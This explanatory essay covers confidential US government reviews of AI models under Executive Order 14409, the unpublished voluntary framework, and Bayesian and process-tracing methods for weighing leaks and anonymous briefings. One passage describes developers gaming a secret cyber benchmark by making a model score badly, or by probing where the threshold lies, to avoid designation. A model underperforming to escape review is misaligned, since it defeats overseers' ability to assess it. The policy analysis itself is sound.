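# How Outsiders Infer the Workings of Confidential Government Reviews of AI Models

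## What is secret about government reviews of AI models, and what is public?

In a government review of an AI model, a state agency, or testers acting for one, examines what the model can do and what harm could result, usually before the developer releases it to the public. The United States, the United Kingdom and China all run some kind of review. When a review is confidential, the government does not publish the criteria, the procedure or the results, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence such as testimony, leaks, redacted files, company statements and model release dates.

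In the United States, developers hand over their models by agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI have done so since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In late June, the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models, according to Hale's *We hope to sign the agreement soon* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was responsible for testing under these agreements. CAISI took a new name in the autumn of 2026, and by October Reuters was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in *US AI testing agency officials to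 move to White House* (2026).

Testers probe a model for abilities that an attacker could use. In 2026 the US government has worried most about hacking, meaning finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. That worry grew sharply after Anthropic announced in April that its model Mythos was unusually good at this, as the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes.

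A review can lead to no action, private advice to the developer, a changed safeguard, a delay, restricted access or withdrawal. Two of the more severe government interventions came in June 2026. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released a public version of its newest models, the Commerce Department used export-control rules to order the company to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not easily tell which users were foreign nationals, so it suspended the models for everyone, as the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) explained to its clients. Two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had asked it to do so. OpenAI released the model generally in July, after officials gave what Axios called a green light.

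### The five parts of a review

A government review of an AI model has at least five parts, and the government can publish or withhold each one separately. The legal basis is the statute, order or agreement that lets an agency test a model and act on what it finds. The criteria are the rules and thresholds that determine which models the agency reviews and what counts as a concern. The procedure covers who does the testing, how long it may take, who decides, and how a developer can object. The individual results are the findings and the outcome for one named model. The totals are how many models the agency reviewed in a year, how long the reviews took, and how many models it restricted.

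For decades, US export controls have combined public thresholds with classified methods of assessment. The government published the thresholds, such as the bit length of an encryption key or the performance of a chip, so that companies could work out their own obligations. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) offers this as a model for AI. CAISI's early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI show a different mix. Their existence was public, and they gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. But they made no provision for public transparency about the testing, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service explainer for legislators. CAISI nonetheless published several evaluations of Chinese models.

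The totals are among the most useful information for an outsider, because without them nobody can tell whether a restricted release is one case in three or one in three hundred. They also reveal the least about the tests.

### The text of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, and its full text is public in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). Most of it covers the defence of government networks, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and the prosecution of people who hack with AI. Section 3, which is less than a page long, covers model review.

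The legal basis is therefore public, but it is thin. The order invokes the President's general authority and names no statute that would let an agency compel a developer to submit a model. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory scheme without such a statute or a new one from Congress. Section 3(c) bars anyone from reading the section as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so a developer can decline to take part. Under section 5(c), the order gives no one a right enforceable in court, so a developer that takes part and dislikes the decision cannot sue on the basis of the order.

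Section 5(a) of the order preserves the powers agencies already hold by law. The Commerce Department used one of these, export control, against Anthropic ten days after the order was signed. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only and amounts to a licensing system. That is a judgement about the pressure on companies, and it can't be settled from the order's text. But under the text, any compulsory restriction on a model must rest on a law other than the order, so an outsider who sees such a restriction should ask which law applies.

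Section 3(a) of the order instructs several agencies to build a "classified benchmarking process" that measures the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to determine the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies include the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the military's signals-intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The order does not name CAISI, and it gives CAISI's parent, NIST, only a consulting role. Section 3 also does not mention biological weapons or loss of human control over a model.

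This kind of threshold makes it harder for outsiders to guess who is covered than earlier ones did. The previous federal threshold was 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. Outsiders can estimate how much computation a company used from public facts about its chips, but they can't estimate a score on a test whose questions and pass mark are both unknown. The Congressional Research Service has pointed out to Congress that the order does not define a covered frontier model in any other way.

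The NSA Director has the power to designate models, but the order is worded loosely enough that careful readers disagree about what that power covers. After a passage on the benchmark, the threshold and the sharing of assessments, the order continues, "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", in consultation with other officials. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes this to mean the final decision on whether a given model meets the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) finds two powers in it, to set the standard and to apply it. Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) reads it as the power to decide when to share assessments with developers. The nearest determination the phrase could grammatically refer to is that of the threshold. The Federation's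 reading is probably the one that applies in practice, since the order names no other official to judge individual models.

Section 3(b) of the order calls for a voluntary framework to be designed with developers. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether a model still in development meets the designation, give the government access to a covered model, and work with the government to choose the trusted partners, the organisations that receive such a model before general release. The government's access may last up to 30 days before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners". News reports often shorten this to 30 days before release, but the period ends when the partners get the model. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have it before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

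The same passage makes government access subject to confidentiality, nondisclosure and intellectual property requirements. Part of the secrecy around a review therefore protects the developer's trade secrets, and would exist even if the government had no secrets of its own.

The order tells agencies to share individual assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it has no provision for releasing totals. Hickok writes that it also provides no unclassified summary for Congress, no role for the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor), and no access through freedom of information requests. The last claim goes further than the text. The order does not mention the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal agency records, and a president cannot repeal a statute by omitting it from an order.

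### From testing agreements to an unpublished framework

The order came while CAISI's programme was growing, four weeks after it had added three companies to its agreements. An earlier draft of the order reportedly gave the government 90 days with each model, rather than the final 30, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

On 9 June, a week after the signing, The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models but continue testing internally while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo, which summarised the story, got no reply from the White House or CAISI, and a White House spokeswoman's statement to the Journal neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. On 26 June, Senator Budd wrote to the National Cyber Director and the White House science adviser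 asking for CAISI's research to be published "to the extent possible". His letter cites the Journal article as its source, so it does not independently confirm the report. Publication did not stop altogether, since NIST has since listed evaluations of two Chinese models that came out after the reported instruction, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

The order's deadline for both the benchmark and the framework was 1 August. On 3 August a White House official announced that the voluntary framework had been complete by the deadline, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* first reported. The official would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported the same confirmation that day, also without details. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

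White House staff walked invited companies through the AI framework on 4 August, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, citing three sources, reported that the administration did not intend to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking for its release by September. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the framework was still not public on 13 October.

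### Classified, or only withheld

The President's order classifies the benchmarking process. Axios treats the threshold as classified too, which is a natural reading because the threshold comes out of that process. The order does not classify the voluntary framework, and it neither requires nor forbids its publication. Officials chose to withhold it. When Axios raised this, a White House official granted that the material might be unclassified but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

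That remark gave no reason for the refusal. On 4 August, Fortune (2026) quoted Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the decision "baffling". The magazine could not establish whether the reason was national security, a wish to avoid comment from outside experts, or something else. Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models were covered, what the thresholds were, or who was on the list of trusted partners. The order gives a reason for keeping the thresholds secret, but none for keeping the list secret.

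An official who reveals a classified threshold risks prosecution, and normally only people with security clearances may see it. An unclassified framework can be shared with company lawyers and policy staff who hold no clearance, and evidently it has been, so many more people can describe it to outsiders. The White House could also publish the framework without amending the order. Even though the threshold is classified, nothing in the order prevents the NSA from issuing a plain description of the kinds of ability that lead to designation.

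### Is the secrecy justified?

Several critics of the framework themselves make a serious argument for keeping the benchmark secret. A test of hacking ability consists of actual attacks. Hickok writes that if the government published the test, adversaries could work out which exploits it can and cannot detect. A columnist at Semafor adds that early access is meant to give the government a head start on offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, knowledge that any state would want to keep to itself.

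Another worry is that developers who know a test's questions can train a model on them, so the score is no longer a reliable measure of the model's abilities. Because a high score brings a model under review, a developer that wanted to avoid the designation would want its model to do badly. Published limits carry a similar risk. De Mooy concedes that a company can keep its training computation just below a limit, or add abilities afterwards through further training that takes little computation and does not count toward the limit.

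But the risk of gaming does little to justify withholding details of the test from the public, because the developers are the ones with a motive to game it, and the framework gives them access to some of this information. They can ask whether an unfinished model would be covered, and may learn how it scored. A developer that asked about enough versions of a model could find roughly where the threshold lies, which a university researcher with no model to release could not do.

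Critics mostly object to secrecy that extends beyond the content of the tests. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) accepts that the government should withhold details useful to attackers, but sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the evaluation criteria. De Mooy, at Tech Policy Press, argues that classification should protect technical findings but not the existence, duration or outcome of a review. She asks for yearly unclassified figures on models reviewed, time taken and results, which would not help a hacker. She also wants any developer that the government restricts to receive a written explanation and be able to appeal to a different authority. Finally, she wants developers to be allowed to release a model when the review period expires unless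 the government invokes a defined legal power. An agency might answer that such a deadline rewards a developer for stalling.

The secrecy about eligibility for early access looks hardest to defend. In early August, De Mooy estimated that roughly 100 organisations had early access to restricted models. Nobody had published the criteria for choosing them. There may be a reason to withhold the names, since thieves could use a list of partners to work out where to look for the models, but the criteria would help them very little. The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish qualifications for trusted partners based on the function an organisation performs.

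The Federation's other proposal would keep the benchmark classified but bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. The Federation objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and judges models by it, which leaves no outside expert to catch errors. The research centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the companies whose models they would test. The agencies would still make the final decision. This arrangement would take time and money, and the public would still see no results, but it would address the concern that the test itself might be wrong, which publication alone does not.

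Much of the disagreement is about what a review is for. Londoño assumes that it should give the public a second opinion on a company's safety claims, which it can't do if the results are secret. He adds that silence invites suspicion that a model was approved because its developer had friends in the White House, or blocked because its developer had enemies there. On Semafor's account, the purpose is early warning, which can be given in private. The order's text fits Semafor's account better, since it covers securing infrastructure and doesn't mention certifying models to the public. But once officials ask a company to hold back a product, as they did with GPT-5.6, the review is being used to control releases, whatever its intended purpose, and the critics' questions about criteria and appeals apply.

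Semafor's columnist suggests one more explanation for the secrecy, besides national security and favouritism: there may not be much to hide yet. The science of testing these models is young, and a framework written in sixty days may contain few firm rules. Outsiders can't tell whether officials are withholding a thin document that would embarrass them or a detailed one that they have good reason to protect.

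## How far should indirect evidence change a conclusion?

An outsider who wants to know whether a review framework is thin or detailed has to work out what each kind would lead people to say and do, look for those signs, and then decide how much to change their mind. For example, company lawyers who had seen a detailed framework could describe its deadlines and name the official who makes the final decision, while lawyers who had seen a thin one could speak only in general terms.

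Political scientists call this method process tracing. They use it to explain single events, such as a war or a tax reform, that have too few similar cases for statistical analysis. Van Evera, in *Guide to critical thinking, research, data and theory*, illustrates it with the theory that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs. In one version, the impact showered the globe with molten rock and started forest fires everywhere, and the smoke blocked the sunlight. If so, sediment from the period should contain soot all over the world, which geologists can check. Nobody saw the impact, but researchers can look for the evidence each step would have left.

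The same approach works for the claim that government reviewers can block the release of an AI model. If they can, a developer must hand over the model before release, testers must pass their findings to someone with authority, that person must tell the developer, and the developer must change its plans. Each step involves people who might talk and documents that might become public. An outsider can list such evidence before searching, which makes it harder to treat whatever turns up as confirmation.

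### Four kinds of test

Van Evera, a political scientist at MIT, judges a prediction by its certainty and its uniqueness. A prediction is certain if it must come true whenever the theory is right, and unique if no other known theory makes it. Combinations of the two give four kinds of test.

A hoop test has high certainty but little uniqueness. A murder suspect who was out of town that day is innocent, but being in town does little to show guilt, because thousands of other people were there too. A smoking-gun test has high uniqueness but low certainty. A suspect seen holding a smoking gun moments after the shot is probably guilty, but not being seen with one does little to show innocence, because most murderers never are. A doubly decisive test has high certainty and high uniqueness. Bank security footage that shows the robbers' faces can convict the guilty and clear the innocent. A straw-in-the-wind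 test is low in both. A historian who believes that Hitler ordered the Holocaust would expect to find a written order, but its absence does not settle much, because he could have given the order orally. Van Evera warns that most predictions are of this last kind.

In terms of probability, certainty is the chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true, and uniqueness is high when there is little chance of finding it if a rival claim is true. Dividing the first chance by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. When a search finds nothing, the ratio compares the chances of finding nothing. The numbers in this table are invented to show the pattern.

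| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if the rival is true | Effect of finding it | Effect of not finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw-in-the-wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 to 1 for the claim | 1.5 to 1 against |
| Hoop | 98% | 50% | about 2 to 1 for | 25 to 1 against |
| Smoking-gun | 20% | 1% | 20 to 1 for | about 1.2 to 1 against |
| Doubly decisive | 98% | 2% | 49 to 1 for | 49 to 1 against |

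Suppose the rival claim is that reviewers can only advise. Government access to models before release is then a hoop test, because reviewers need early access whether they block or advise. A letter in which an official forbids a launch would be a smoking gun. The full text of the framework would be close to doubly decisive on whether reviewers have a formal power to block, since it would normally state any such power, though informal pressure might not appear in it. A postponed launch is usually a straw in the wind, because bugs and chip shortages also delay launches.

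In *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) argue that the four names are unnecessary, because evidence always supports a claim to some degree and never simply passes or fails it. They prefer to estimate the ratio directly. They cite political scientist Andrew Bennett's example of a supposed smoking gun that has a 20% chance of appearing if the theory is true and a 5% chance if it is false. The ratio is only 4, which they consider too weak to deserve the name. The names are still useful to an outsider as a reminder that finding a piece of evidence and failing to find it can carry very different weights.

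### Bayes' rule and the problem of the shared briefing

Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability that gives the correct way to update a belief. In its simplest form, it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds of 4 to 1 mean four chances in five, or 80%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds, even if it sounds dramatic.

In an invented case, an outsider thinks it equally likely that reviewers can block a release and that they can only advise. Three newspapers then report that reviewers can block a release, each citing a different unnamed official. The outsider judges each report to be four times as likely if reviewers can block a release as if they can only advise.

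If the three officials learned this separately, the ratios multiply (4 × 4 × 4), and the odds rise to 64 to 1, or about 98%. But if all three are repeating what one speaker said at a briefing they attended, as could happen after an event like the White House's session for companies on 4 August, the outsider has only one piece of evidence, and the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. The claim is thirteen times as likely to be false in the second case, although the newspaper stories could be identical in both.

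Most real cases fall between these extremes. For example, the second official might have been at the briefing but also read a draft of the rules. Their report might then have a ratio of 2 once the first is known, and the third report a ratio of 1.5. The combined ratio would be 12, and the probability about 92%.

Fairfield and Charman state the general requirement that each new piece of evidence be judged in light of the pieces already counted. They imagine a researcher who interviews an informant in December and later finds a newspaper article from May that tells the same story. The interview can't have influenced the article, but the informant may have read it, so the article should surprise the researcher less than it would have before the interview. When sources are very closely connected, Fairfield and Charman merge them. In their study of a Chilean tax reform, they counted statements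 from a former president and a finance ministry official as one piece of evidence, because people in the same government would have talked to each other and settled on a similar account.

Whether two sources are independent depends on the hypothesis being tested. Officials at two rival agencies may be good checks on each other about whether a model failed a test. But if the hypothesis is that the White House gave every agency the same misleading line, those officials are no longer independent, because both would repeat it. An outsider therefore has to reassess the sources' independence for each rival explanation.

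Sometimes an account names the source it relies on, as when Senator Budd's letter cited The Wall Street Journal for the reported pause in CAISI's publications. More often, an outsider has to look for clues to the source. Two accounts probably have a common source if they share an odd phrase or the same mistake. They are more likely to be independent if they agree on the main point but include different details that fit different people's jobs.

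The order in which reports arrive makes no difference to the final odds. If an outsider would have reached a different conclusion by reading the same reports in reverse, they have made a mistake, most likely by giving too much weight to the first one.

### What is the claim competing with?

A likelihood ratio compares two claims, so the choice of rival claim can change the result. Fairfield and Charman give the example of suspect A's glove turning up at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence against A if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other suspect is A's bitter former spouse, who had access to A's things and a motive to frame A. An investigator can't clearly say how likely the glove would be "if A is innocent" without first deciding who else might have committed the murder.

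How strongly evidence supports an explanation can depend on which rival it is compared with, as Fairfield and Charman's Chilean case shows. In 2005 Chile's right-wing opposition accepted the end of a tax subsidy that benefited the rich. Fairfield argues that the opposition feared losing votes after the president publicly challenged it on inequality during an election campaign. Informants reported that the governing coalition had considered the same measure during several earlier reforms and dropped it each time because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman judged this testimony about a thousand times more probable under Fairfield's explanation than under the rival explanation that Chile's political institutions encourage consensus, since those institutions had existed all along and had not produced agreement before. They judged it only about twice as probable under Fairfield's explanation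 as under another rival, that wealthy Chileans had less to lose from the measure by 2005.

Someone studying a confidential review also has to consider several rival explanations. Suppose a developer withdraws a model shortly after the government tests it. The withdrawal is good evidence that reviewers can block a release if the only alternative is that they can merely advise. It is much weaker evidence if a different agency may have acted under a different law, as the Commerce Department did when it used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. It may be almost worthless if the developer had found a serious flaw itself and was about to withdraw the model anyway.

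Several explanations can also be true together. A 2019 addendum to Collier's (2011) article on process tracing makes this point, citing work by Zaks that distinguishes rival explanations that exclude each other from those that can operate together. A developer might delay a model partly because officials asked and partly because it wasn't ready. Fairfield and Charman solve this by dividing the possibilities more finely, for example into mainly the officials' request, mainly the developer's own reasons, and a roughly equal mixture. That makes the arithmetic valid, but the outsider has to make more guesses, and some evidence won't distinguish between the mixtures.

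### What a person's statement proves

Most evidence about a confidential review is something a person said, and Fairfield and Charman advise treating the statement itself as the evidence. An outsider who reads that an official called a review voluntary has learned only that the official said so. They should then ask how likely the official would be to say it under each competing explanation.

In one example, an adviser to a president claims that Congress passed a pension reform because the president made a persuasive speech to the public. The rival explanation is that the president's chief of staff bribed members of Congress. The adviser would gladly credit the speech if it were the real cause, but would also have good reason to credit it if the bribery were. How far the statement favours the speech explanation depends on how much the researcher trusts this adviser not to lie, so the researcher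 has to weigh this particular statement against these two explanations rather than rely on a general grade for the adviser's honesty.

By the same reasoning, official statements range from nearly worthless to very informative as evidence. A spokesman who calls a review light and voluntary would probably say so whether or not officials were pressuring companies, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. An official who admits that a review took longer than promised has much less reason to make that up. A developer that complains about a burdensome review may be telling the truth, but it also has a commercial interest in lighter regulation. A developer that boasts of having triggered a review may want customers to think its model is unusually powerful.

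### The arithmetic of silence

Outsiders also have to interpret what they don't see. A lack of reports of reviewers restricting a model might mean that it hasn't happened, or that it has and nobody talked.

If each adverse outcome, such as a delay or a restriction, independently has a 20% chance of becoming public, the chance that all of them stay secret is about 51% for three outcomes (0.8³) and 11% for ten (0.8¹⁰). If there were no adverse outcomes, silence would be certain. Silence therefore favours "none" over "three" by only about 2 to 1, but over "ten" by about 9 to 1. With these numbers, an outsider could fairly doubt that reviewers have secretly restricted ten models, but would have little basis for ruling out three.

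The conclusion depends heavily on the 20% figure for the chance that an outcome becomes public. If the chance is 5%, ten outcomes would all stay secret about 60% of the time, so silence is hardly evidence. If it is 50%, all ten would stay secret only about once in a thousand times.

The assumption that outcomes become public independently is just as important and easier to overlook. Suppose there is an even chance that the confidentiality agreements work perfectly, so that nothing comes out, and an even chance that they work badly, so that each outcome has a 40% chance of becoming public. The average chance is still 20%, but the probability of complete silence about ten outcomes is now about 50% instead of 11%, because silence is certain if the agreements work perfectly. Outcomes may well be linked in this way when developers sign the same nondisclosure terms with the same agency.

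Some outcomes are also more likely than others to become public. When Anthropic suspended two models in June 2026, every user could see that they were gone. A government that forced another developer to withdraw a popular model could not hide it, so the lack of any report is strong evidence that this has not happened. Private advice to a developer could stay secret for years. Restricting a model the public has never heard of would be harder to hide than private advice but easier to hide than withdrawing a popular model.

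Van Evera makes the related point that a test can be unfair to a true theory, which may fail because some other force hides the effect it predicts. Looking for leaks about the classified benchmark is such a test. The threat of prosecution keeps officials quiet, so finding no leaks is weak evidence about the benchmark's contents. Finding none about the unclassified framework would be more informative, because more people can discuss it at less risk. A month of silence is also weaker evidence than two years of it, during which officials leave their jobs, companies fall out with agencies, and courts order documents to be released.

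### How intelligence analysts grade sources

Intelligence agencies have long faced the same problem. NATO's grading system, which goes back to British naval intelligence in the Second World War, gives every report a letter for the reliability of the source and a number for the credibility of the content. Each scale has six grades, and analysts are supposed to apply them separately, because a source's reliability does not determine whether a particular report is true.

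The standard that Dragos reproduces grades sources by letter and information by number. A source rated B has a record of success but still leaves some doubt in a particular case, one rated E has "proved unworthy of any confidence", and one rated F has no record by which to judge its reliability. For information, 1 means that other sources confirm it, 5 means that it is improbable, and 6 means that its truth cannot be judged.

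To a newspaper reader, an unnamed official rates an F, which means the source's reliability cannot be judged. The reporter may know that the official has been right a dozen times, but the reader can only go by the newspaper's own record with similar stories. The official's claim often starts at 3, "possibly true", and should reach 1, "confirmed", only when an independent source supports it. Three officials from the same briefing are not independent of each other.

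The grades are useful as a checklist, but they can't be turned directly into likelihood ratios. An official with an excellent record may still have a strong motive to deny one particular thing. Analysts also tend to give matching grades, such as B2 or C3, which suggests their opinion of the source influences their opinion of the content.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence oversees the US intelligence agencies. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015) lists further factors that affect a source's quality, including the source's access to the information, motivation, possible bias and expertise, and the age of the information. Age matters for draft policies because they can change. A source who had seen only the early draft of Executive Order 14409, with its reported 90-day review period, could have been honest and still wrong about the final rule.

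The same standards require analysts to express probability in words from a fixed scale. "Likely" means 55–80%, "very likely" means 80–95%, and "almost certain" means 95–99%. In the invented case, the claim is "almost certain" if the three reports are independent, but at most "likely" or barely "very likely" if they all come from one briefing.

Analysts may also state a level of confidence, usually high, moderate or low, which describes how good the basis for the judgement is. ODNI forbids them from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Even professionals have found the distinction hard to maintain. National Intelligence University (2024), using information up to April 2019, reported that the directive setting these standards had never defined the confidence levels. Agencies all gave most weight to the quality of the sources, but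 only some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. Many seemed to choose "moderate" by default. ODNI later revised the standards, in June 2023, according to its *IC Analytic Standards*.

The paper illustrates the confusion with an invented example. A writer can reasonably say with moderate confidence that one country will probably invade another, but it makes no sense to say with low confidence that it will almost certainly invade, because such poor evidence can't justify near certainty. An outsider can make a similar mistake in the other direction by counting the same weakness twice. If they have already cut the odds from 64 to 1 down to 4 to 1 because three reports share an origin, they should not lower the probability again because the sourcing is thin. The confidence level is better used to show how easily the estimate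 could move. An 80% estimate based on one briefing, for example, could change a great deal after a single new document.

### Selective disclosure and deliberate deception

Everyone who knows about a confidential review mostly reveals what helps them, so the facts that become public can all be accurate and still give a false impression.

Suppose an outsider wants to know whether 90% of reviews end without a concern, or only 50%. An agency publishes five results, all clean. If the agency picked the five at random, the chance that all would be clean is about 59% under the first hypothesis and about 3% under the second, so the results favour the first by about 19 to 1. But if the agency publishes only clean results and has at least five of them, all five would be clean under either hypothesis. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and the outsider has learned nothing about the proportion, even though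 every published result is true.

How someone selected the evidence can matter more than the evidence itself. An agency that committed in advance to publishing every fifth review would give outsiders far more information than one that published the same number at its own discretion. Selective disclosure can also make silence informative. If a developer normally announces that the government tested its models and found no serious problems, and then launches one without such an announcement, something may have changed. But the change might only be a stricter confidentiality clause, which an outsider would have to rule out before inferring that the tests found serious problems.

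Deliberate deception is rarer but does more damage. In its standards, ODNI tells analysts to consider "possible denial and deception". Denial means hiding real evidence, and deception means supplying false evidence. Denial weakens conclusions drawn from a lack of evidence, because the evidence would be missing even if the claim were true. Deception weakens the evidence that looks strongest, because a deceiver, like the former spouse who plants a glove, tries to produce what an investigator would find convincing.

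Even a small chance of forgery can greatly weaken strong evidence. In the table above, the evidence had a 20% chance of appearing if the claim was true and a 1% chance if it was false, a ratio of 20. Suppose that evidence is a letter in which an official forbids a launch. If the possibility of forgery adds 5 percentage points to the chance of seeing the letter when the claim is false, that chance rises from 1% to 6%, and the ratio drops to a little over 3. A document that nobody can trace therefore deserves much less trust than its detail might suggest. An outsider can restore most of the letter's weight by verifying it, for example by confirming its reference number with a second person or getting an agency to acknowledge it.

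Suspicion needs limits, though. Anyone can explain away any evidence by supposing a clever enough deceiver, and a theory that fits every possible observation can't be tested. Deception is one rival explanation among others, so it needs a prior probability and a deceiver with a motive and the means. A foreign intelligence service might want to make the US review look chaotic, and an agency might want adversaries to think its benchmark is better than it is. It is harder to think of a motive for forging a routine scheduling email.

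### Are the numbers only guesses?

One objection to this approach is that nobody can measure the likelihood ratio of a newspaper story. A physicist can calibrate an instrument to learn how often it gives a false reading, but nobody has a similar record of how often unnamed officials are wrong about AI reviews. Assigning a likelihood ratio of 4 to a story that seems "fairly convincing" may only make a vague impression look scientific.

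Fairfield and Charman, who recommend the method, accept most of this. They write that probabilities in this kind of research can't be specified unambiguously and that numbers may disguise the ambiguity "with false precision". They think giving a range instead of a single number doesn't solve the problem, because the ends of the range are guesses too. They also found the work burdensome. Their full analysis of one Chilean reform was longer than Fairfield's original article, which had covered that case and three others. Students who took a day or two of training were not ready to use the method, and some students' reasoning got worse before it improved. Other methodologists have questioned whether the benefits justify the effort, and *Understanding Bayesianism* defends the approach in reply.

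The best argument for using numbers anyway is that they show which guesses matter. An outsider can change one guess at a time and see whether the conclusion survives. For the invented case of the three reports, each with a ratio of 4, the results look like this:

| Probability before the reports | After, if all three have one origin | After, if all three are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 88% |
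| 25% | 57% | 96% |
| 50% | 80% | 98% |
| 75% | 92% | 99.5% |

If the reports are independent, people who started far apart end up fairly close together, and even a sceptic who initially gave the claim a 10% chance now thinks it is probably true. But if the reports have one origin, the same sceptic still thinks the claim is probably false. Two people who disagree about the claim would therefore do better to find out who attended the briefing than to argue about how much they trust anonymous officials in general.

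The ratio of 4 is also a guess, and it can be varied in the same way. Starting from even odds, three independent reports with a ratio of only 2 each give odds of 8 to 1, or a probability of 89%, the same as a single report with a ratio of 8.

Fairfield and Charman ran this kind of check on the Chilean case. They concluded that a reader could reject their explanation only by starting with an extremely strong belief against it or by arguing that the evidence was far weaker than they had judged, so a critic knows which judgments to dispute. Where people can't agree on prior odds, Fairfield and Charman suggest reporting only the likelihood ratio and letting readers apply it to their own.

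Weight of evidence can be measured in decibels, the unit of loudness, because people notice differences in evidence roughly as they notice differences in sound, by proportion rather than absolute amount. Multiplying the likelihood ratio by 10 adds 10 decibels, so a ratio of 4 is worth about 6 decibels. One suggested standard treats about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000, as decisive. By that standard, three independent reports with a ratio of 4 each, worth about 18 decibels together, strongly support a claim but do not settle it.

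The method is least reliable when the evidence is weak and points in different directions, since a small change in any one guess can then reverse the conclusion. Fairfield and Charman note that natural scientists trust a signal built up from noisy data only when they understand the sources of error well. Outsiders studying a confidential review usually lack that understanding. Hardly anyone can tell a ratio of 1.5 from a ratio of 1.1 by judgement alone, but over ten faint clues the difference is large. If each clue has a ratio of 1.5, the combined odds are about 58 to 1 in favour, and if each has a ratio of 1.1, they are less than 3 to 1.

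## What have leaks and anonymous briefings revealed about the US rules?

Almost everything outsiders know about the contents of the US voluntary framework comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Outsiders can't check those accounts against the framework itself, but they can check an earlier leak about the same policy, because reporters obtained a draft of the executive order in May 2026 and the government published the signed version in June.

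### The draft order of May 2026

Before anyone published the draft, reporters relied on people who described it to them. ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public* collected several of these accounts. Axios reported that the government might get new models 90 days before the public. A source told Reuters that operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks, could also get them early. CNN noted that some AI companies wanted 14 days instead of 90. A White House spokesperson told Reuters that the reports were "speculation".

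Trump called off the signing on Thursday 21 May, and the draft order then spread quickly. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the full text, which had come from "a source with knowledge of the negotiations", and noted that Politico appeared to have published it first.

On model review, the draft is very close to the signed text in the Federal Register. Both set up a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities, give agencies 60 days, and rule out mandatory licensing in the same words. Both also contain the loosely worded sentence about the NSA Director's "determination", which careful readers still interpret differently. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, identifies two notable differences. The draft gave the government access for up to 90 days, while the signed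 text allows up to 30, and the signed text adds the Commerce Secretary to the officials the lead agencies must consult. The law firm Freshfields pointed out that the first change limits how long the government has a model to itself.

Earlier descriptions of the order were less accurate than the draft text. ITPro wrote that developers "could be forced" to hand over models, but the draft makes this voluntary. It expected the Pentagon to set up the clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, but the draft gives that job to the Treasury Secretary and involves the Pentagon only through consultation with the NSA. It also expected the order to ask developers for access to their infrastructure, which the draft does not do. Some of these differences may not have been mistakes, because the order changed several times during the negotiations and a source could have correctly described an earlier version.

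Errors also appeared after the draft became public. The scheme was voluntary in both the draft and the signed order, but in June The Next Web described the draft as a "90-day mandatory pre-release review period". The University of Georgia's copy of *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, a news story that draws on two officials, correctly reports that little changed apart from the length of the review, but also describes the 90 days as a requirement. A reader of either account would conclude that Trump had turned a compulsory scheme into a voluntary one.

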